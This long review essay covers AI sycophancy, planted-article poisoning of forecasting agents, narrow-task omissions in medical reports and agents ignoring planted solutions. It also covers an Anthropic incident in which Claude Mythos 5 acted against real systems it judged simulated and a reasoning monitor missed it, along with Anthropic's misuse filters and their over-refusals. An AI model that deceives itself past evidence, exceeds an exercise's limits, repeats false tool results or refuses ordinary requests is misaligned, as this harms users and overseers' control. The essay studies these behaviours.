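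### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

The definitions allow a model to avoid both failures, as the selective model in the first table does. A method that makes a model less responsive to every claim only works like a higher alarm threshold. To reduce both failures, a method has to make the model better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

None of the methods that Shapira and colleagues tried was designed to reduce sycophancy while preserving updating on good evidence. The system prompts did not mention good evidence, and the examples used to decide which weights to protect from pruning included no corrections from credible sources. The researchers left these out on purpose to see whether updating would suffer. Their results are good evidence that suppressing sycophancy without regard to updating does harm, but they don't show that every method of suppressing it must. The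 researchers describe reducing sycophancy without impairing updating as an open goal that will probably require targeted training.

Ma and colleagues tried such training on their four models, using pairs of better and worse replies. On one set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure reduced how often it abandoned right answers by 33 percentage points, but also reduced how often evidence corrected its wrong ones by about 50 points. Training for both resistance to pressure and openness to evidence improved both in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and data set. In the best case, Llama abandoned right answers 47 points less often and corrected wrong ones 14 points more often. These results refute a fixed trade-off between the two aims, but the method is unreliable, since it failed to improve both in the other seven combinations.

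**Reward decomposition** gives each requirement its own part of the training reward. Mohsin and colleagues first recorded the model's reply to each background text without pressure. They then applied pressure and rewarded the model for staying close to its earlier reply to the same text. Because the reference reply changes with the text, a model that ignores the evidence loses reward. They added separate rewards for taking the position the text supports and for getting facts right, and penalties for hedging and for agreeing with the user's opinion.

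After training, the effect of stronger pressure on Mistral-7B's replies to opinion questions fell from 0.081 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between its replies to opposing texts rose from 0.19 to 0.27. In a separate test with suggested wrong answers, all five models became about 16 points less sycophantic, though they still followed the suggestion 53% to 64% of the time. Removing the pressure term from the reward mainly increased sensitivity to pressure, and removing the position term mainly reduced sensitivity to the text, which suggests that training can adjust the two sensitivities separately.

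There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The same small model that calculated the rewards also scored the main results, and the separate test covered only sycophancy. One table also gives negative values for a measure that cannot fall below zero.

**Attention steering** leaves the model's parameters alone. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, first ask the model to quote the parts of a prompt that are user pressure and the parts that are relevant information. As it answers, they reduce the attention it gives to the pressure and increase the attention it gives to the information. If the selected words receive a share s of the model's attention, multiplying their weight by λ changes that share to

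λs / (1 + (λ − 1)s).

With λ = 0.3, the setting they used for pressure on one model, a share of 20% falls to 7%.

They built a benchmark that applies pressure and contrary information to the same questions, both separately and together. When both are present, the model's original answer, the user's answer and the text's answer are all different, so the reply reveals whether the model was stubborn, sycophantic or responsive to the text. The results for Qwen3.5-9B were:

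| Method | Followed the user's wrong claim | Adopted the answer in the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Filtering the input | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| Decoding that favours the supplied text | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| Attention steering | 6.0% | 60.2% |

Two existing methods each reduced one failure and worsened the other, while attention steering reduced both. Plain instructions also helped. In a two-turn version that combined pressure and information, Qwen3.8-27B adopted the text's answer 31% of the time. This rose to 61% with a system prompt explaining the difference between information and unsupported claims, and to 75% with attention steering.

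The benchmark is seriously limited as a guide to good judgement. Its contrary texts are deliberately false, but it counts believing them as the correct response, so a model that accepted every document it read would get full marks for updating.

**Room to reason** helps in a different way. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small models' answers with a doubt that contained no new information. With replies of at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, accuracy changes by

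(1 − a)·c − a·k.

From an initial accuracy of 66%, the longer replies raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, while the short ones lowered it by 1.3. A challenge helps overall only if the initial accuracy a is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects when challenged and k is the share of right answers it abandons. A challenge is therefore more likely to lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right.

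In this model, longer replies made self-correction much more common but did not reduce sycophancy. Across Lee's comparisons, they increased corrections by 6 to 31 points and changed the share of right answers that were abandoned by between −0.4 and +5.2 points. They also weakened the link between the two behaviours. With short replies, an internal signal that predicted which wrong answers the model would correct also helped predict which right answers it would abandon, but with longer replies it no longer did. Shapira and colleagues asked for only the letter of the chosen option, so their results may overstate the link if the models did little reasoning first.

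The best evidence that one model can avoid both failures comes from *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), which tested thirteen recent models on engineering problems about trusses. Each model received a correct student solution and a message from the student insisting that it was wrong and that a professor and the answer key disagreed with it. Among the problems each model had solved itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct work in 1.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 50%. When the work contained an error and the student only asked whether it was correct, every model found at least 90% of the errors.

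The models weren't defending their earlier answers, so this is not quite a test of stubbornness. The researchers also didn't ask a neutral question about correct work, so some rejections may have had nothing to do with pressure. A model can also recalculate the forces in a truss without having to trust anyone, but it can rarely check a report of a recent event that way.

### Planted evidence

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested forecasting systems that search for news, summarise it and estimate a probability. They used 500 questions with known outcomes, a collection of 17.4 million articles and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of their three systems, 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% rose above it after they planted a single article favouring "yes". The average forecast rose by 13 percentage points.

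Some of these changes would have happened anyway. Running the same system again moved 12% of forecasts across the 50% line, and adding five balanced articles on the topic moved 30% of the eligible forecasts upwards. Five planted articles moved 74% upwards, so about 44 percentage points of that effect came from their content. The systems were also poor forecasters. Their average squared error with news was 0.18 to 0.25. Giving every question a 15% chance, the share that turned out "yes", would have produced an error of 0.13.

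Five planted articles raised the average forecast by 21 to 22 points whether their labels named major news agencies, obscure sites or the most common outlets in the collection. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores the source of its information. This may be partly because the system reduces each article to bullet points before making a forecast and isn't instructed to keep the publisher's name.

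They tested three defences:

- Accepting only the 2,000 most common publishers reduced the share of changed forecasts to 14%, close to the level of chance. It failed when the articles carried false publisher names, so a real system would need verified sources instead of labels.
- Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median reduced the share to 18% for one planted article, but only to 52% for five, which could outnumber the genuine ones. This method also made ordinary forecasts more accurate.
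- Filtering out text with the statistical signs of machine writing removed all the planted articles at first, but most articles written to look less typical got through.

Keeping only the most relevant articles made the problem slightly worse. The planted articles seemed more relevant than genuine ones, so they made up a larger share of the evidence after strict filtering.

Larger models do respond to sources. The frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed a textbook far more readily than a user, and *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that read images as well as text trust some news brands more than others, and that this trust correlates with a professional rating of the outlets. But a larger model that trusts a source's name can be misled when a claim is falsely attributed to that source. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the "textbook" was just a sentence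 in the prompt, and it was always wrong on the questions the model had first answered correctly. These studies don't show how often one planted article would change a frontier model's forecast, though Lu and Zhang cite a few earlier cases in which fake news pages misled research agents built on such models.

Signs of careful method can also mislead larger models. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure. They measured the influence of one source as

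(model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's figure − average of the others),

which is 0 if the model sides with the others and 1 if it adopts the source's figure. When that source stood alone and described a plausible method, its influence on Opus 4.5 was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. One impossible statistic was a margin of error 50 to 60 times too narrow for the size of the sample. Opus 4.5 identified that flaw every time when asked to review the claim by itself.

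Asking the models to check whether each source's statistics were consistent usually made them rely less on valid statistics too. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce general scepticism instead of better judgement. This is true of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which the influence of valid and impossible statistics fell by similar amounts. The conclusion is too pessimistic about Opus 4.5, for which the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.43 and that of valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. Opus 4.5 also found the flaw reliably when given the claim alone, so a developer could also have each source's figures checked separately before the model combines them.

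## Reporting important things the task did not ask about

The wording of a request affects whether a model mentions a danger, just as it affected whether Opus 4.5 pointed out an impossible statistic. A model that would describe a danger when asked a broad question may leave it out when asked a narrow one.

### The Inattentional Gap

Psychologists call the human version of this inattentional blindness. In a famous experiment, roughly half of the people who were counting basketball passes in a video failed to report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow task has a similar effect on AI models. For one model and one input, the Inattentional Gap is

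gap = R_open − R_task.

R_open is 1 if the model reports the danger when the instruction asks for everything important, and 0 if it doesn't. R_task is the same measure for the narrow instruction. The average covers only inputs where R_open is 1, so a danger that the model can't recognise doesn't count towards the gap.

Shin generated 64 written descriptions of scans by combining eight lung nodules with eight serious findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can quickly kill the patient. Shin gave each description to four models with three different instructions. The table shows how often the models mentioned the serious finding.

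| Model | "Report only the nodule" | "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" | "Report all clinically significant findings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 9% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 48% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 53% | about 100% |

The figures in the middle column are probably somewhat too low. The two language models that judged the answers read only the first 1,500 characters, so they could have missed a warning further down. When Shin repeated this test with judges that read whole answers, the gap was still large, and the two GPT-4o models mentioned the finding in 19% to 20% of cases. Both models completed the nodule work-up in about 90% of cases, so a test of the requested task alone would have given them a high score.

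The breadth of the answer seems to matter more than the amount of work. With a single question about the nodule, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the other finding. With three questions, answers were over 1,000 characters and Haiku mentioned the other finding in 88% of cases, though the GPT-4o models still never did.

In a second experiment, Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the same four models either to count the ribs or to describe everything they saw. When counting ribs, the GPT-4o models never mentioned the star, and the Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When describing everything, the four models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of cases. The image set was small and included two duplicates and two pictures that weren't X-rays, but leaving those out didn't change the direction of any result. A star is also much easier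 to describe than a real second disease, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

Shin then gave 24 of the written scenarios to three larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the danger in 0% to 9% of cases under the two narrow instructions. GPT-5 never mentioned it, although the result for the work-up request rests on only nine usable pairs of answers. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases. It still did so in 96% of cases when the instruction forbade any other finding or safety warning and said that including one would count as failure. One of its reports began with "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request".

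### Whether the models were only following instructions

One could argue that a model asked about a nodule has done its job even if it leaves out a collapsed lung. Shin replies that instructions also cause people to miss things. In the gorilla experiment, people miss the gorilla because they were asked to count passes, and in one study, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked about ruling out melanoma.

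This shows that the two effects have a similar trigger, but not that the omission is an error. That depends on what the user wanted. Shin's instruction "Report only the nodule" tells the model to leave out the collapsed lung. A hospital might have a good reason for that, for example if the answer goes into a database field for nodules and another system checks the rest of the scan. The 0% under that instruction is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Shin's other narrow instruction, which requests a detailed work-up, doesn't rule out other findings, and a doctor who gives it would almost certainly want to know that the patient might die within the hour. The gaps of 47 to 92 percentage points under that instruction are therefore stronger evidence of a fault.

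In the terms of the earlier specification table, a life-threatening finding should count as a signal whatever the question was, unless the person responsible for the system has decided otherwise. Opus 4.8 behaved as if that rule had no exceptions. This is safer for the patient, but it could annoy a hospital that had a reason for excluding such findings. Shin reports no matching test of Opus 4.8 on scans without a second finding, so the model may also raise false alarms.

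The models received the finding as text, so a failure of perception can't explain the written results. Other research shows even more directly that a model can register a problem and still not mention it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered what 14 models received from a web search, a code-running tool or a second model. When the search results contained a plausible false answer, the models passed it on in 68% of cases. Only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result from the search or code tool included a warning to the user about a conflict, and most of those warnings came from one model.

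Some of the models had detected the error. When the larger of two Qwen reasoning models repeated a false result from the code tool, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% of the time. These percentages exclude runs in which the model detected and corrected the error, so they don't measure how often it repeated an error after detecting it. Still, a developer who reads only the final answers will underestimate what the model has detected.

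### Agents that ignore what they find

Agents, which are models that work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results, come across many things they weren't told to look for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) use the term environmental curiosity for the ability to recognise and investigate such things when they are relevant. They test for it with solution injection, which means planting a complete solution where the agent is likely to see it. In two sets of programming and terminal tasks, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the working folder. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing emails and calendars, it was a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

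| Tasks | Agent saw the solution | Agent opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The file's name made little difference. On SWE-Bench, agents used the file in only 7% of runs when its name included an instruction to read it first.

More reasoning helped on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench, raising the reasoning effort of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from low to high increased use of the solution from 11% to 37%. This was partly because the agent saw the file more often, but use also rose from 18% to 46% among runs in which it saw the file. On AppWorld, use stayed below 1% at every level of reasoning effort.

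Adding a file-editing tool to the basic command line had the opposite effect. It cut gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution on SWE-Bench from 16% to 8% in one agent framework and from 17% to 11% in the other. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with a dedicated editor start editing instead of looking around first.

Narrow training also made models less likely to use the planted solution. A model trained on AppWorld tasks used it at least once in ten attempts on 27% of those tasks, compared with 42% for a model trained on more varied terminal tasks. The specialised model solved more AppWorld tasks on the first attempt (44% against 35%), but the broader model did slightly better over ten attempts.

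Engländer and colleagues conclude that the settings that produce the most curiosity also give the best results on the original tasks. The prompts they tried fit this conclusion, but the editing tool does not. Telling the agent to investigate every file it found raised use of the planted solution on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37% and success on the unmodified tasks from 40% to 44.5%. The editing tool made agents less curious but more successful. In the first framework, it raised success on the unmodified SWE-Bench tasks from 6% to 51%. An agent that knows exactly how to do a job may lose little by ignoring its surroundings, as long as they contain nothing important.

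### Whether ignoring a planted answer is a fault

A low rate of using a file called solution.sh could be a sign of good judgement. An agent that opens the file may be cheating. In an exam, it should leave the answer key alone, and developers work hard to stop models from exploiting such shortcuts. Running an unknown script because its name suggests a solution is also risky, since an attacker could have put it there.

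The agents' reasoning gives little support to this interpretation. Engländer and colleagues had another model classify the runs in which an agent saw the solution and didn't use it. The agents never gave suspicion of a trap as their reason, and they said they preferred their own approach in at most 5% of these runs. On SWE-Bench and AppWorld, the reasoning usually didn't mention the solution at all. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in about half of these runs but mostly did nothing further. Models don't write down everything that influences them, so the agents may have been cautious without saying so. But more reasoning led the agents to use the solution more, which would be odd if careful thought were holding them back.

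The measure still can't separate good behaviour from bad, because it counts any command that refers to the solution. An agent that opened the file, recognised an answer key and chose not to use it would count as having used it. If an agent told the user about the file without opening it, which is probably the best response in most real tasks, it would count as having ignored the file. A fairer test would plant something the agent plainly ought to act on.

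*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to send messages about passwords to two colleagues. After writing to the first, it tried to open a chat with the second, but the attempt failed. The screen still showed the first colleague's chat, but the agent carried on as if the switch had worked and sent the second colleague's password to the first.

### Discounting evidence about the surroundings

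An agent can also notice something unexpected and explain it away. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models acted against real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to believe the systems were part of a simulation. It now thinks that belief came from biased reasoning, and says it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

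The main evidence comes from showing the same material to fresh copies of the models. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 reviewed each command result from its incident separately and classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the results as real at only 1% of its steps. It treated them as part of the simulation at 72% and didn't address the question at the rest.

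That comparison exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies had to answer a question that the original model mostly wasn't considering. The figures for a second, unreleased model are more informative because they come from a period when it was trying to work out whether the internet was real. It judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to a real system, while a fresh copy judged that 66% did.

Some difference is reasonable even here. The instructions ruled out internet access, and the fresh copies saw each result without the preceding context. By Bayes' rule, a model that initially assigns a 99% probability to being in a simulation should still favor that explanation after seeing one realistic web page. If each result were twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, and the results were independent, seven of them would bring the probability of a real connection to 56%. They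 aren't independent, because a very good replica would produce all of them. But a working copy of the whole internet is very unlikely. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge possible real-world effects as the evidence accumulated. The share of its answers acknowledging them peaked at about 88%, shortly after it had settled on a harmful plan, and had fallen to about 15% some 200 steps later.

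Mythos 5's actions responded to the evidence even less than its stated beliefs did. Anthropic replayed the moment before that decision with stronger signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet made it abandon that route every time. The model was therefore under-sensitive both in how it read the evidence and in how it acted on it.

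These results depend on edited transcripts and on how other models classified the answers. The wording of a question also affected what Mythos 5 said. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. It also tried to read the model's beliefs from its internal activity, but considers those results only weak support.

### Irrelevant text that changes the answer

A model that took everything around it seriously would have the opposite problem. Research on this goes back to at least 2023, when Shi, Chen and colleagues published *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, which *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) cites as earlier work. Models have improved a lot since then, but they still have this problem.

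Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems with and without a red herring. This was a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but wasn't needed. Adding it lowered the chance of a right answer by 12.3 percentage points, from an average of 59% on the original problems. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the most affected lost 27 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't reduce the red herring's effect. The models also rated the altered problems as easier, so these ratings would not have warned anyone. Akimitsu gives no figures for people, who might well be misled by the same passages.

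Meaningless text has a less obvious effect. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of them. But as with changes of phrasing, the average can hide changes on single questions. If the extra text lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 50% on one question and raises it from 50% to 90% on another, their average accuracy stays at 70%.

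Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N,

where Δᵢ is the change in the chance of a right answer to question i. In the example, the instability is 40 percentage points. They also report the average drop in the worst-affected tenth of questions. Both figures would be above zero even if the text had no effect, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers estimate that chance component and subtract it.

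By these measures, GPT-5.5 was fairly stable, with an instability of 1.4 to 4.9 points and a drop of 4 to 12 points in the worst tenth. Mistral Large 3 was less stable. On a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell by only 3 points on average but by 53 points in the worst tenth. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero on two of the benchmarks, so a tester can't use one list of fragile questions for every model.

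The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced the instability, while Akimitsu found that reasoning models lost as much accuracy as the others. This may be because the studies used different kinds of distraction. A model that reasons for longer can easily ignore nonsense words, but it may build a plausible economic passage into its argument. Akimitsu also compared different models instead of giving one model more or less time to reason, so other differences between the models could have hidden a benefit from reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) complicates the comparison further because it placed long passages of Shakespeare before problems and reports that irrelevant context makes models reason for less time.

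AI medical advice can suffer from both false alarms and missed signals. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and on 1,000 versions with changed details that should not have affected the advice. All the systems did worse on the changed versions. Omissions, such as not recommending a test that the patient needed, made up more than 80% of their severe errors. The automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it, so the true share may be lower.

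### Remedies and the false alarms they add

The most direct way to fix a narrow answer is to have a second reader check it for important omissions. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original descriptions of 24 scenarios and GPT-4o mini's reports on them, and asked it to flag any critical finding missing from the reports. Sonnet found all 24 dangers, none of which GPT-4o mini had mentioned. Sonnet had left out about half of such findings when given the work-up instruction, so the broader question probably helped more than the choice of model.

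Shin also gave the reviewer 24 scenarios with nothing dangerous to find, and it raised a false alert in three. In one, it disputed how the report had classified the nodule, and in the other two it objected that the report didn't say something was normal or stable. It didn't invent an emergency in any of them. If 20 of every 1,000 scans contained an unrequested danger, the reviewer would find those 20 and raise about 120 false alerts on the other 980, so about one alert in seven would be real. With only 24 cases, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%, which would mean between about 26 and 317 false alerts on those 980 scans. A hospital would need a more precise estimate before deciding whether its doctors could check every alert.

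A reviewer is useful only if it is capable enough and sees the right material. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found that combining AI models improved medical advice only when a strong model did the final review, and that a poorly arranged team could do worse than a single model. Teams of models from different developers did better than a model reviewing its own work, probably because they made different mistakes. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning to catch sabotage and severe recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's explanations that the systems were simulated. Shin's reviewer avoided this risk by going back to the original description. A reviewer of agents should likewise look at the command results before it reads the agent's interpretation of them.

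Developers can instead give the first model an explicit duty to report. This takes fewer resources but has worked less well. Yang and colleagues tested three additional instructions on six models. The table shows the averages for web search.

| Added instruction | Accuracy when results were correct | False results passed on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Disclose any conflict | 93.3% | 72.0% |
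| Compare results with what you know | 90.9% | 67.6% |
| Check conflicts with further tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% |

The instruction to disclose conflicts barely changed what the models passed on. The comparison helped more but made them doubt good results too, as the lower accuracy shows. Checking with further calls seems the best of the three because it did not lower accuracy, though it presumably takes more time and money. Neither column shows how many warnings users received or how many were false, which are the figures that matter most for a duty to report.

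Telling a model to be thorough also has mixed results. In the medical study, prompts that encouraged complete advice improved general-purpose models but made specialised clinical tools worse, perhaps because their developers had already tuned them for such questions. In Shin's image study, the instruction to describe everything unexpected led GPT-4o to report an artificial object in 36% of images that had none. The Claude models did so in 0% to 18% of such images, and no model did so when counting ribs.

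Instructions also lose their effect as a task goes on. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were within the exercise, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. A standing rule at the start of a long task may therefore be much less effective than the same rule repeated before each risky step. Engländer and colleagues also found that a prompt to reflect, sent just as the agent saw the planted solution, raised use of that solution from 37% to 53%. But they knew when to send the prompt, and a developer usually won't.

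Another approach is to make reporting a problem an acceptable way to finish. Anthropic told the unreleased model that if a failure in its environment made the task impossible, it could end the exercise without penalty by giving a valid reason. In replays from the point where its assigned target went offline, the model always ended the exercise this way within four turns. In replays from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns 40% of the time. This option might also lead a model to give up on a difficult task it could have finished, but replays of a broken exercise can't measure that.

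Shin proposes that safety tests require a system with a narrow task to report unrequested dangers at no less than some fixed fraction of the rate it achieves under an open instruction. A system that warned about everything would pass such a test, so the test also needs a limit on false alarms, measured on inputs with nothing to report. The medical study's ratings don't provide that limit, because its experts judged only harm to the patient and left out the cost to the health system.

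*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) comes closer to what is needed by scoring medical recommendations separately for harm (care wrongly given or withheld) and "overburden" (unnecessary escalation). Doctors kept both low, while the models varied widely. Most models matched the doctors' accuracy on the original cases, but superficial changes in how a case was presented often made their errors worse.

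## Setting the strictness of misuse filters

Companies that offer AI models to the public also have to prevent harm without burdening people needlessly. They use filters to stop the models from helping with dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. A false alarm, called over-refusal, is when the filter blocks a request that the model should answer. A miss, called under-refusal, is when the model answers a request that it should refuse.

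A miss could contribute to mass deaths, while a false alarm may delay a student by a few minutes, so weighing the two harms gives a very low threshold for blocking a request. But harmless requests are far more common than dangerous ones, so a mediocre filter with a low threshold would block a great many harmless requests.

### A cheap check followed by a stronger one

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution" of written rules that says what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Developers use the rules to generate artificial examples for training the filter. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards,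 from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already produces as it writes an answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even a small separate model. The probe needs so little computing that it can check every exchange, meaning a user's request and the model's answer.

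If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Only a high final score leads to a refusal. In a background trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

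The probe can be this sensitive because its false alarms only require some extra computing. If the probe alone decided what to refuse, it would refuse 55,000 of every million exchanges at the same threshold. A low threshold is also useful because the classifier never sees an exchange that the probe misses, so it can't correct the error.

Let H₁ and F₁ be the probe's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and let H₂ and F₂ be the rates for the final decision on the exchanges that the probe escalates. Then

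overall hit rate = H₁ × H₂, and overall false-alarm rate = F₁ × F₂.

Almost all traffic is harmless, so F₁ is about 5.5% and F₂ about 0.9%, which gives a combined false-alarm rate of about 0.05%. If, for illustration, H₁ is 99% and H₂ is 95%, the system catches 94% of dangerous exchanges. To reach a false-alarm rate of 0.05% by itself, the probe would need a much stricter threshold. Its hit rate would then fall to 74%, on the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width.

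Combining the scores also helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared several filters on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain dangerous information. They first set each filter to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, following the Neyman–Pearson approach. The probe and the Haiku classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone. They also missed fewer than a combination of two separate classifiers did.

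Like a patient monitor, the probe also smooths its score so that a single spike doesn't trigger a flag. A flag blocks the rest of an answer, so without smoothing, one misleading word could cut off a harmless reply. The researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens in training and switched to a running average in use.

### How much the new design improved

Anthropic describes the change in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, as an 87% drop. But the two figures come from different samples and use different units. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured the 0.38% on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and one conversation can contain many exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the refusal rate for their own version of the old design, which gives a fairer comparison:

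| Design | Computing cost, relative to the old design | Refusals on real traffic | Serious failures per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, with separate checks of requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, with a smaller classifier first | 28% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

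Refusals fell by about a third in this comparison. The final design refuses slightly more requests than the two intermediate ones, but it uses far less compute.

The paper's headline saving in computing, a factor of 40, is relative to the single classifier for whole exchanges, which uses the most computing of any design in the table. Relative to the old design, the saving is a factor of about 29. Anthropic says the filter now adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run a model. Some of the saving did not come from using two stages. Computing fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third designs, but an updated classifier and more efficient software would have cut it by a factor of 3 on their own. Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe then cut it by another factor of 8.

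The evidence on misses is weaker. A serious failure here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. Testers found only one in about 198,000 attempts on the final design. At the old design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final design is probably harder to defeat, but this comparison doesn't establish that. It also doesn't show how many dangerous requests get through in ordinary use. Measuring that requires audits of traffic the filter did not flag.

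Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless requests, whereas the paper defines it as the share of all requests that the system refused. The difference is small if dangerous requests are rare. If 10 in every million requests were dangerous and the system refused them all, 490 of its 500 refusals would still be false alarms.

### From exchanges to sessions

A rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but people who use a model for long tasks may have many exchanges in one session. If each exchange has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a session of 100 exchanges is

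1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ = 4.9%.

It is 0.5% for a session of 10 exchanges and 39% for one of 1,000. This only illustrates the arithmetic and does not explain any company's reported figure.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a biologist's questions resemble dangerous ones far more often than a novelist's do. Suppose all the false alarms fell in one session per thousand, and the filter flagged half of the exchanges in those sessions. The rate per exchange would still be 0.05%, but only 0.1% of sessions would contain any false alarms. The users in those sessions would find the model nearly useless for their work, so a company needs to know how the errors are distributed as well as how many there are.

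### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader filters. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers because it is good at hacking. Fable's filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which here means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a filter flags a request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

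Anthropic said that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and were "stricter than would be ideal". Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Fortune (2026) that some harmless requests might be blocked at first. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), she calls the settings "deliberately more conservative".

Anthropic argued that Fable could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or developing a biological weapon. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for narrower filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The fallback also makes a false alarm less harmful, since a weaker answer is usually better than none. This justifies a lower threshold than if the system refused outright.

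However, developers who built products on Fable had to switch the automatic fallback on, according to Anthropic's developer guide. Otherwise, a flagged request ended in a refusal.

The average of under 5% is also a poor guide to the rate for any one group of users. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, from Understanding AI, reports that a journalist there asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after the release and got a reply from the weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

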